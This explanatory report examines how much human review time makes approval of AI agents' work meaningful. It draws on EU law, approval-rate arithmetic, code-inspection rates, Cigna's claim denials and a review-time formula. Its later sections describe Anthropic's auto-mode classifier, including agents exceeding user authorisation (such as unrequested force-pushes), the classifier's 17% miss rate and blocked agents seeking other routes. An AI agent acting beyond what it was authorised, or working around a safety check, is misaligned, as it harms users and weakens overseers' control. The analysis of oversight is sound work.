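# How much human review time makes an approval of AI agents' work meaningful

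## What it means for an approval to be meaningful

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. It can run code, edit files, send messages and operate other software, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has read the agent's output. The usual precaution is to have a person approve the work. But agents now work for minutes or hours between human inputs, and a person who followed every step would lose much of the time the agent saves. So the person looks at part of the work, or at all of it quickly, and approves it. People disagree about how much review time such an approval needs. Some want a minimum, some want to pass routine approvals to automated checks, and others hold that nobody can approve work they do not understand.

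People approve single actions, plans and finished work. A permission prompt is a request to approve one action, such as running a command, just before the agent takes it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of every action unless the user changes that default, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In plan approval, the agent sets out what it proposes to do, and a person accepts, amends or refuses the proposal before work starts. When the finished work is software, a person usually reviews and approves a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes, before it is merged into the main code. The payments company Stripe reports that each week it merges more than 1,300 agent-produced pull requests after human review, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working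 draft on how banks could document what their agents may do.

A permission prompt shows the reviewer one command, often with little sign of its purpose. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, but the agent may depart from it. A pull request contains every change to the code, which may be far too much to read closely. Later refusals also waste more work, since refusing a command loses seconds while refusing a pull request can mean discarding the whole run.

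### Three tests

A meaningful approval passes three tests.

A meaningful approval requires *detection*, which means that the reviewer would probably have refused the work if it had been bad. Good results cannot establish this, because the reviewer may never have seen bad work. If an agent made no mistakes last month, its record would be spotless even if the reviewer had approved everything without reading it.

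*Understanding.* The reviewer knew what they were approving, including what it would change and what would follow if it went wrong.

*Power.* The reviewer could have said no, and the refusal would have stopped the work.

An approval can meet one of these criteria and fail another. A developer who runs good automated tests before approving may catch most faulty code with only a vague idea of how the code works. A specialist may understand a change fully but have no authority to delay the release. Avoiding damage depends most directly on detection, which is also the hardest of the three to observe.

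### How EU law words the tests

Two European laws contain requirements of this sort. Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes remote biometric identification. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee such a system to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article covers understanding and power in some detail but includes detection only as an aim. It doesn't specify what share of faults overseers must catch or how long they must spend on a review. The closest it comes to a numerical standard is a rule that two competent people must separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts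 on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

The other law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under the official EU guidelines of 2018, an organisation cannot avoid this rule just by having an employee click "approve". The oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

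*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), adds the condition that the reviewer must have enough time for each decision. The authority gives the example of a person who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. Over an eight-hour day that comes to 21 pages a minute, which the authority considers generally unfeasible even for someone competent, qualified and well equipped. The note gives no threshold for how much time is enough.

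A heavy workload can also keep reviewers from using their power to refuse. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary of a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, describes advisers who had the authority to override a system's classifications. They often could not use it because of excessive workloads, insufficient training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation.

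Article 14 does not yet apply. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and to August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the late arrival of the technical standards that providers need to comply as one reason. Article 22 of the GDPR applies now, but the EU is negotiating a wider reform of the GDPR. The digital rights network EDRi believes the European Commission's original proposal would have weakened the article, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' first compromise draft left out the change. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027,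 according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), so the final wording is still undecided.

An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both articles, since its pull requests are neither decisions about individuals nor part of a high-risk use. For most approvals of agents' work, the two laws impose no duty, but their careful wording is useful.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

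The catch rate is the share of bad items that reviewers reject or correct. A false alarm occurs when a reviewer rejects a good item. The base rate is the share of items submitted for approval that are bad.

Suppose that one request in 1,000 is bad. A perfect reviewer, who refuses every bad request and no good one, then approves 99.9% of requests. A reviewer who approves everything without looking reaches 100%. The best and the worst possible reviewer stand a tenth of a percentage point apart. More generally, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of good items that the reviewer wrongly refuses, then

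$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - f - b\,(c - f)$$

When *b* is tiny, the catch rate almost drops out of the formula, and false alarms account for nearly all of the variation. Here are four imaginary reviewers, each with 10,000 requests of which 10 are bad:

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
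| Refuses 1 in 100 at random | 0.1 on average | about 100 | 99.0% |
| Catches 9 in 10, refuses 1% of good requests | 9 | about 100 | 98.9% |

The last two have practically the same approval rate, even though one of them decides at random. A 97% approval rate for permission prompts is no easier to interpret, because at this base rate at most one refusal in thirty would have stopped anything bad.

People fear that a high approval rate reflects automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without enough checking. But automation bias lowers the catch rate without changing the base rate, so it barely affects the approval rate. Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this duty for focusing on providers, which leaves system design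 and the context of use inadequately addressed as causes. Even a reviewer who is fully aware of the bias may also have too little time to check the work, for example when they have to get through 21 pages a minute.

Hsu and colleagues propose judging approvals by how reviewers behave. In one tier of their autonomy scale, a person approves every material action an agent takes. A bank could claim that tier only if its logs contained substantive approvals, where reviewers took time and sometimes edited or rejected the proposal. If the logs showed that reviewers consistently accepted proposals by reflex, the agent would move up to the next tier, even if the software still required a click for every action. In that tier, the agent handles the whole task and calls on a person only when it needs help.

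This rule is sensible, but the arithmetic above applies to it too. A very reliable agent gives its reviewers little to edit or reject, so the logs of an attentive reviewer and a reflexive one can look alike. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a reviewer who handles 10,000 requests will see about ten bad ones, and someone else then has to identify them. Hsu and colleagues also suggest getting around this with seeded errors, which are known faults planted among the real requests and intercepted by the system before they can do harm. Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly, but the draft only offers them as something to consider and reports no results from using them.

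### Review time against the amount of work

Review time has to be judged relative to the amount of work reviewed, because twelve minutes is long for one command but short for a new payment system. The review ratio is active review time divided by a measure of that work, and its value depends heavily on the measure chosen.

Suppose an agent writes 1,200 lines of code in 30 minutes, which would have taken a developer 8 hours. The reviewer spends 12 minutes on the code and approves it.

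| Measure of the work | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's running time | 12 minutes ÷ 30 minutes | 40% |
| Human working time replaced | 12 minutes ÷ 480 minutes | 2.5% |
| Lines of code | 12 minutes for 1,200 lines | 0.6 seconds a line, or 6,000 lines an hour |

Reviewing 1,200 lines in 12 minutes means reading 6,000 lines an hour, far faster than code review guides recommend. A manager who hears the same 12 minutes described as "40%" will probably think the reviewer was diligent.

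Running time is easy to record but a poor guide to the amount of work. Anthropic's fast mode makes its Opus 4.6 model generate output 2.5 times faster than usual. If the whole run in the example sped up by that factor, it would last 12 minutes, and the ratio of review time to running time would rise from 40% to 100% with no change in what the reviewer did. Human working time better reflects the difficulty of the task, but someone has to estimate it because no developer did the work. Lines of code can be counted exactly and give some indication of how much there is to read, but a line count gives 500 lines of routine test data the same weight as 500 lines that control who can log in. None of the three measures is right for every purpose, so a claim that reviewers spend "a fifth of the time" on review is meaningless without a stated measure.

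The numerator, active review time, is the minutes a person spends examining the work, excluding the time the work waits in a queue. If an agent opens a pull request at 10:00 and a person approves it at 16:00, the timestamps are six hours apart, but the active review may have taken twelve minutes or twelve seconds. The interval between request and approval is only an upper limit on active review time. Time to approval, one of the indicators that Hsu and colleagues list, can therefore expose a careless approval, such as 1,200 lines approved two seconds after the request, but a long interval doesn't show that anyone reviewed the work carefully.

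### How long agents run, and how users' habits change

The best public figures on these habits come from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026. The study measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

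The 30-minute run in the example was therefore rare in October 2025. But counting turns is a misleading way to measure work, because one 45-minute turn runs as long as sixty median turns combined, and the reviewer receives all of its work at once.

Experienced users also auto-approve more and interrupt more. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, with no permission prompts to answer. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. On that basis, the company advises against rules requiring human approval of every action.

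That interpretation is plausible, but the data do not establish it, because users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If those shares hold for experienced users, they correct the agent in roughly 3 turns out of 100. Nobody counted the turns that needed correcting but were not corrected, so the share of errors that users catch is unknown. Anthropic suggests other possible causes for the shift. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and because the product starts with manual approval, some of them may be changing a setting they never liked.

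The study also covers agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, and for these it counts tool calls, each a single use of a tool by the agent. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People were less involved where the work was harder to check, partly because approving each step gets more tedious as tasks get longer. But only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so a reviewer who finds a fault late can often still undo it.

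All of this describes one company's customers, mostly programmers, in late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have improved a good deal since. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, half of an ordinary working week. Anyone who keeps the default settings will spend a fair part of that time answering permission prompts.

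## The case for a minimum review time

Supporters of a minimum review time start from the fact that a very short review cannot be careful, although taking longer doesn't guarantee care. Someone who had no time to look at the work would have approved it whether it was good or bad, so the approval fails the detection test however skilled the reviewer is. The minimum is hard to set because it depends on what the reviewer is looking at, how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

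### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known example comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Its PxDx system compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each illness. When a claim didn't match, the system marked it for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported, from internal Cigna documents, that the company's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

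At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. One medical director signed 121,000 of them. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

These doctors were approving a computer's proposals to refuse payment, so a bad item was a claim that Cigna should have paid. ProPublica described one such claim, for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor presumably took longer than the first but reached the same wrong answer.

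Nobody knows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. ProPublica later reported a letter in which the chair of a congressional committee noted that about 80% of appeals against denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans succeeded. That figure doesn't estimate PxDx's error rate, because those denials concerned requests for approval before treatment, and patients with a strong case are more likely to appeal.

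Cigna called the original report "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to describe the system as letting doctors reject claims without examining them. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, a trade-press defence, adds that many insurers, including Medicare, publish rules about which diagnoses justify which tests. That is a fair argument for having such rules, since a doctor may add little by rereading every claim that breaks a sound rule. But it is a poor defence of the doctor's signature, which gave patients reason to think that a doctor had considered their claim.

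Regulators in several states began asking questions, and patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) holds that Cigna could not read this promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a separate claim under California law, the judge wrote that doctors who average 1.2 seconds per request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight".

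The word "allegedly" matters because a judge at that stage has to assume that most of what the plaintiffs allege is true. In the same order, the judge dismissed the PxDx claims of three plaintiffs after Cigna produced evidence that the system had never handled their cases. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the federal law on employee benefits and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027. No court has yet found that the 1.2-second reviews broke the law, but the judge treated the time per case as evidence of whether any oversight took place, which is the argument for a minimum review time.

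Few people would defend a review time of 1.2 seconds, but four minutes is harder to judge. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases at Cigna for nearly 15 years, told Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, that her managers had threatened to fire her for working too slowly. She caught mistakes by reading patients' records and checking medical studies. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. Cigna's dashboards for early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a request for advance approval and four and a half for a decision on a hospital discharge, according to a copy of the article republished by the physicians' group PNHP. Cigna described these times as averages, but Day and others said they were maximums. Day recalled colleagues complaining that nobody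 could do the job well in four minutes.

The story doesn't establish whether four minutes was enough, but it does show that the pressure is toward faster reviews. An employer can see slow reviews on a dashboard the same day, whereas the errors a fast reviewer misses may never be found. A minimum time would give someone like Day a rule to cite when pressed to go faster.

### The pace of careful reading

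Software engineers have recommended reading speeds since the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a procedure that IBM used for its own programs. Four people inspect the code: a moderator, the designer, the programmer who wrote it and a tester. Each first studies the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour. Then they meet, and one of them explains the code aloud while the others look for errors, at about 150 lines an hour. They have to cover every piece of logic and every branch at least once. They only record the errors, and the programmer fixes them afterwards. If the fixes change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

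Inspecting the 1,200 lines in the earlier example this way would take each person 9.6 hours of preparation and 8 hours of meetings. Four people would spend about 70 hours checking code that a developer could have written in 8. IBM could justify the expense because an error found late cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix as one found early.

Hardly anyone uses Fagan's method now. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) trace how lighter methods replaced it. One reason was a study by Lawrence Votta, which found that people discovered most defects while preparing alone, so the meetings added little. Today a reviewer usually reads a pull request alone, on a screen, when it suits them. Dropping the meetings removes nearly half the hours, but someone still has to read the code.

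A common rule of thumb for that reading is about 200 lines an hour. *Inspection team*, a University of Ottawa teaching page, gives this speed for a team and counts comments as lines. *Inspection rate*, a University of Washington lecture slide, gives a stricter rate of 90 to 125 statements an hour for the review itself. At 200 lines an hour, the 1,200-line pull request needs 6 hours, which is twelve times the agent's running time and thirty times the 12 minutes the reviewer in the example spent.

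Under Fagan's advice, the 6 hours of review would take more than one working day. Most teams find fewer errors after about two hours, so Fagan recommended sessions of at most two hours and no more than two sessions a day. A reviewer who followed both rules would need three sessions and finish the pull request on the second day.

These speeds are not universal. The same article describes a business program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, where the team prepared at 709 statements an hour and inspected at 539. The design and code inspections together found 82% of the errors discovered by the end of six months' use. Fagan noted that Aetna's rates were four to six times those for IBM's systems software. One successful project cannot establish a safe speed, and the 82% leaves out any errors that nobody found. Still, imposing IBM's pace on Aetna's program would have added a lot of reading,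 with at most 18% of the known errors left to find. Even Aetna's team read far more slowly than the reviewer in the example, who got through 6,000 lines an hour.

Outside programming, the best comparison comes from OpenAI's GDPval (2025), which tests AI models on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a finished result, or 27% as long. At the same ratio, reviewing the code in the example, which replaced 8 hours of a developer's time, would take about 2 hours and 10 minutes. That is a third of the time the 200-line rule implies but still eleven times what the reviewer spent. GDPval's review time doesn't show how many faults the experts missed.

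### Limits on a day's work

A rule can limit how many items one person reviews in a day instead of setting a minimum time for each item. US law allows people who examine cell samples under a microscope for signs of cancer to review no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) explains how the limit works. The maximum is for an eight-hour day and falls in proportion for anyone who works less, so four hours at the microscope allow 50 slides. A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each screener within the legal maximum, based on performance, and reassesses it every six months. The regulation forbids laboratories to use the 100 slides as a target.

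Some laboratories use imaging systems that pick out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells, which changes how slides are counted. The screener looks at those parts first. If nothing seems wrong, the screener can pass the slide, and it counts as half a slide, as a pathologist explains in CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. If something looks abnormal, the screener has to examine the whole slide, which adds a full slide to the count, for a total of 1.5.

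| Rule | Slides in a day | Minutes per slide over 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Federal maximum, whole slide examined | 100 | 4.8 |
| Federal maximum, machine-selected parts only | 200 | 2.4 |
| New York State proposal, gynaecological slides | 80 | 6.0 |
| Professional recommendation for a laboratory's average | 70 | 6.9 |

The New York figure comes from the Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), and the recommended average from CAP Today, the magazine of the College of American Pathologists. Because slides are weighted, the limit depends on what the screener finds. If one machine-assisted slide in ten needs a full examination, the average slide counts as 0.6, and the screener must stop at 166 slides. If three in ten do, the average rises to 0.8 and the limit falls to 125. A laboratory that receives more suspicious samples therefore has to give its screeners more time per sample.

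*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, proposes something similar for agents, called "reviewer capacity thresholds". An organisation would decide how much agent work each reviewer can sustainably handle in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. It would then track signs of overload, such as approvals per hour, time spent on each item and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. If the load exceeded the limit, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

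Reid and colleagues understandably give no number for the limit. A cancer screener's slides all take roughly similar effort, but agents produce anything from a one-line fix to a new payment system. A reviewer could easily check 20 one-line fixes in a day, but approving 20 payment systems in a day would be reckless. Any limit would need to weight different kinds of work, as the slide rule does when it counts some slides as half, and nobody has yet worked out the weights for agents' work.

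A daily limit on items lets reviewers move time from easy items to hard ones, which a minimum time for each item does not. A ten-minute minimum would waste most of that time on a spelling correction. It would also be easy to evade, since a reviewer can open the pull request, do something else and approve it after ten minutes. Under a daily limit, reviewers have less reason to skip the review, because finishing early doesn't let them take on more items.

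Either rule would require a lot of labour. If each of the 1,300 agent-produced pull requests that Stripe merges every week needed one hour of reading, and reviewers kept to Fagan's four hours a day, the company would need 65 people to spend all their reading time on them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the reviewers would catch.

### A formula for the best review time

Search theory offers a way to estimate the minimum review time. During the Second World War, the mathematician Bernard Koopman studied how long US Navy crews had to search an area of sea to find a submarine. The industrial engineer Colin Drury later applied the same kind of mathematics to factory inspectors looking for flaws.

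Suppose that a piece of work contains one fault and that the reviewer's attention moves over the work at random. If they have not found the fault yet, the chance of finding it in the next short interval *dt* is *dt*/τ. The constant τ (tau) is a number of minutes that grows with the size of the work, because one glance covers a smaller share of a larger piece. The probability *F* that the fault is still hidden after *t* minutes then falls according to

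$$\frac{dF}{dt} = -\frac{F}{\tau}, \qquad F(0)=1, \qquad \text{so} \quad F(t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

Reviewers also look straight at some faults without recognising them. If *a* is the share of faults that the reviewer could ever recognise, then

$$\text{catch rate after } t \text{ minutes} = a\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

Reviewers find faults fastest in the first minutes. After τ minutes the reviewer has found 63% of the faults they could recognise, after 2τ 86%, and after 3τ 95%. The catch rate never exceeds *a*, however long the review lasts. If Cigna's doctors never saw the patients' records, their *a* was close to zero for any mistake they could have found only by reading those records, and a four-minute minimum would have changed little.

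To find the best time, compare the price of looking with the price of missing something. Let *p* be the base rate, *L* the loss from a fault that gets through, and *c* the cost of one minute of the reviewer's time. (In the earlier formula for the approval rate, *c* stood for the catch rate.) The expected cost of an item is

$$C(t) = ct + pL\left[1 - a\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)\right]$$

Review should continue until one more minute costs exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative of *C* to zero gives

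$$t^{*} = \tau \ln\!\left(\frac{apL}{c\tau}\right)$$

If the result is negative, the best time is zero, because even the first minute costs more than it saves.

To illustrate the formula with invented inputs, suppose τ is 20 minutes, *a* is 0.8, each missed fault costs $20,000, and a reviewer costs $2 a minute.

| Base rate | Best review time | Catch rate at that time | Expected cost with no review | Expected cost with the best review |
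|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 minutes | 76% | $1,000 | $360 |
| 0.5% | 14 minutes | 40% | $100 | $88 |
| 0.2% | none | 0% | $40 | $40 |

The three rows differ only in the agent's reliability. The size of the work, the reviewer and the damage from a mistake are the same, yet the best review time ranges from an hour to nothing. No single review ratio can be right for all three, whether it is based on lines of code, running time or human working time. With these inputs, review stops being worthwhile once fewer than one item in 400 is bad.

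The formula also supports a fixed reading speed for code of one kind, with similar stakes and about the same number of faults per line. Suppose a pull request doubles in length, so that τ rises to 40 minutes. If it is also twice as likely to contain a fault, the fraction inside the logarithm stays the same and the best review time doubles, so reviewers should read every such pull request at the same number of lines per hour. IBM's systems software and Aetna's business program were different kinds of code, so there is no reason to expect one speed to have suited both.

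McCann (2004), in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, calculated the best reading speed in a similar way. His model assumes that the share of faults found falls linearly as reading speed rises, and it weighs the hours spent on inspection against the hours testers would later spend on missed faults. With data simulated to resemble a confidential Lockheed Martin project, total labour was lowest at 91 lines per hour of preparation. Inspections saved more labour than they used at any speed between about 6 and 1,306 lines an hour, but a team that inspected 600 lines at 300 an hour instead of 91 wasted about 42 hours of labour in total. The 6,000 lines an hour in the example is far outside the range where his linear assumption applies.

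### Where the formula supports a minimum

At a base rate of 0.5%, the cheapest review lasts 14 minutes and catches 40% of bad items. A reviewer who stops there would probably have approved the work even if it had been bad, so the approval makes financial sense and still fails the detection test. To catch a share *d* of the bad items, the reviewer needs

$$t_{\min} = \tau \ln\!\left(\frac{a}{a-d}\right)$$

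With the same inputs, the minimum review time for a catch rate of one half is just under 20 minutes. The formula includes neither the base rate nor the costs, so an organisation can set a minimum for each type of work without knowing how often its agents fail. It does need to know *a*, because no review is long enough if *a* is no greater than *d*.

The case for a minimum gets stronger once the model includes the time a reviewer needs to get oriented. Before reviewers can spot a fault in a pull request, they have to work out what the change is for and how the surrounding code behaves. Suppose this takes 10 minutes, during which the reviewer finds nothing. At a base rate of 5%, the best review time rises from 60 to 70 minutes. At 0.5%, the 14-minute review saved only $12 before orientation is counted, and orientation costs $20, so it is cheaper not to review. The best review time is zero until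 the base rate reaches about 0.6%, where it jumps to 27 minutes. A five-minute review is never the right choice on these inputs, because it ends before the reviewer is oriented enough to find anything.

The formula is a simplification. It assumes that people read at random, which few do. Someone who goes through the code line by line, without rereading, finds faults faster than it predicts. The formula also treats every fault as equally hard to find, whereas reviewers find the easy ones early and may need far longer than 3τ for the rest. It assumes steady attention, which Fagan's two-hour limit contradicts. It leaves out the cost of false alarms and any tests or later reviews that might catch the fault, which would make *L* smaller. It fixes the time in advance, although a sensible reviewer who finds one mistake will look harder for others. It also counts only average losses, so it treats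 a one-in-a-million chance of losing $20 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $20,000, though few companies would see them that way.

The inputs are hard to come by as well. A team could estimate *a* and τ by planting errors and comparing how many reviewers find after 10, 20 and 60 minutes. To estimate the base rate, it has to thoroughly recheck a sample of approved work. Rough figures are often good enough, because the best time depends on the logarithm of the base rate and the loss. Doubling either one adds only 14 minutes when τ is 20, so a team unsure whether 2% or 4% of its agents' work is bad is choosing between 42 and 55 minutes. But when the base rate is around one bad item in 400, a team with the same twofold uncertainty can't tell whether anyone should review the work at all.

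## The case for replacing routine approvals with automated checks

Human review is hardest to justify for permission prompts. Suppose a developer's time costs $2 a minute, they could recognise 80% of bad commands, τ is ten seconds for a single command, and one command in 1,000 is bad. By the formula for the best review time, looking at a command pays only if the loss *L* from a bad one is large enough:

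$$L > \frac{c\tau}{ap} = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{6}}{0.8 \times 0.001} \approx 417$$

A bad command therefore has to do more than about $417 of damage for reviewing it to be worthwhile. Losing a temporary file costs far less than that and losing a customer database far more, so a developer who answers a prompt for every action gives most of their attention to commands that don't need review. The calculation also leaves out interruptions. Nobody can start a long task and walk away if the agent will stop two minutes later to ask about something harmless. Supporters of automated checks want a machine to screen routine actions so that people can concentrate on plans, finished work and the few actions that could do serious damage.

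Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The approval rate alone proves little, but the rejection rate suggests that users push back when they have something to judge. However, rejecting a plan may only mean that they prefer a different approach.

Users' settings are better evidence that they tire of prompts. By June 2026, half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without automated checks, these users' commands would often run unchecked.

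### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's automated check is called auto mode. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, sets out the order in which Claude Code handles each action:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or their employer has written to allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules that are so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
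2. The agent can read files and edit those in its working folder without a check, apart from some protected files. The first time it tries to read something outside that folder, Claude Code asks the user.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, mainly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the task.

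The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except for simple look-ups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the design at launch, the company removed the explanations so that the agent's arguments could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the contents, the classifier got worse at spotting actions the user had not authorised. When Anthropic tried leaving out the user's messages as well as this text, the classifier caught more of those actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

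The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasons at more length about the actions the first flags. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%.

By default, the classifier has one absolute prohibition, on sending sensitive data such as secrets or private code to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier should also block a much longer list of actions unless the user has asked for exactly that action. These include releasing software to production, mass deletion of cloud storage, turning off automated tests and merging a pull request that no human has approved. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo"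 doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

The rule about merging is meant to require a person's approval before an agent's code reaches the main branch. At launch, the classifier also blocked agents from pushing changes directly to that branch, but the current defaults allow it. Unless the team has protected the branch, an agent can add code to it without opening a pull request for someone to approve.

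After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, twenty wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions. In practice, wrongful blocks come in clusters, usually because nobody has configured the classifier with the servers and repositories the company trusts. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. In a scripted run, where there may be no user to respond, the agent carries on without the blocked action.

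### From option to default

According to Gaugr, Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an optional preview for Team plan customers. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake could do little damage. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. In late October Anthropic began extending the default from Claude Code to most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

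By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions still start with manual approval if they are scripted or if the organisation uses the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The default that Anthropic described in February, a prompt for every action, therefore lasted about six more months for most individual users.

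In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of critical infrastructure, and in its August announcement it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. To follow that advice, users have to switch to manual approval for such work or write rules that force an approval prompt.

### Dangerous actions that the classifier misses

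Before launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic has since changed the model and the rules.

The reason for the misses is more worrying than their number. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. The agent presumably interpreted the request the same way, since it tried the command. Both are Claude models, so they seem to share a blind spot, which hiding the agent's explanations cannot remove. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) also found that the checkers in three coding agents,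 including Claude Code, missed many actions that users had not authorised. They missed far fewer when given an explicit statement of what was allowed.

Anthropic replies that the 17% miss rate has to be compared with what the user would otherwise do. Someone who had switched off all checks gains one that stops about five in six of these actions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Whether it is an improvement therefore depends on how carefully people actually review.

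### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic tried to answer that by comparing real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales, one for harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the harm scale, 0 meant a reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage to a production system (such as deleting rows from its database), and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company.

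Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more for severity and that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

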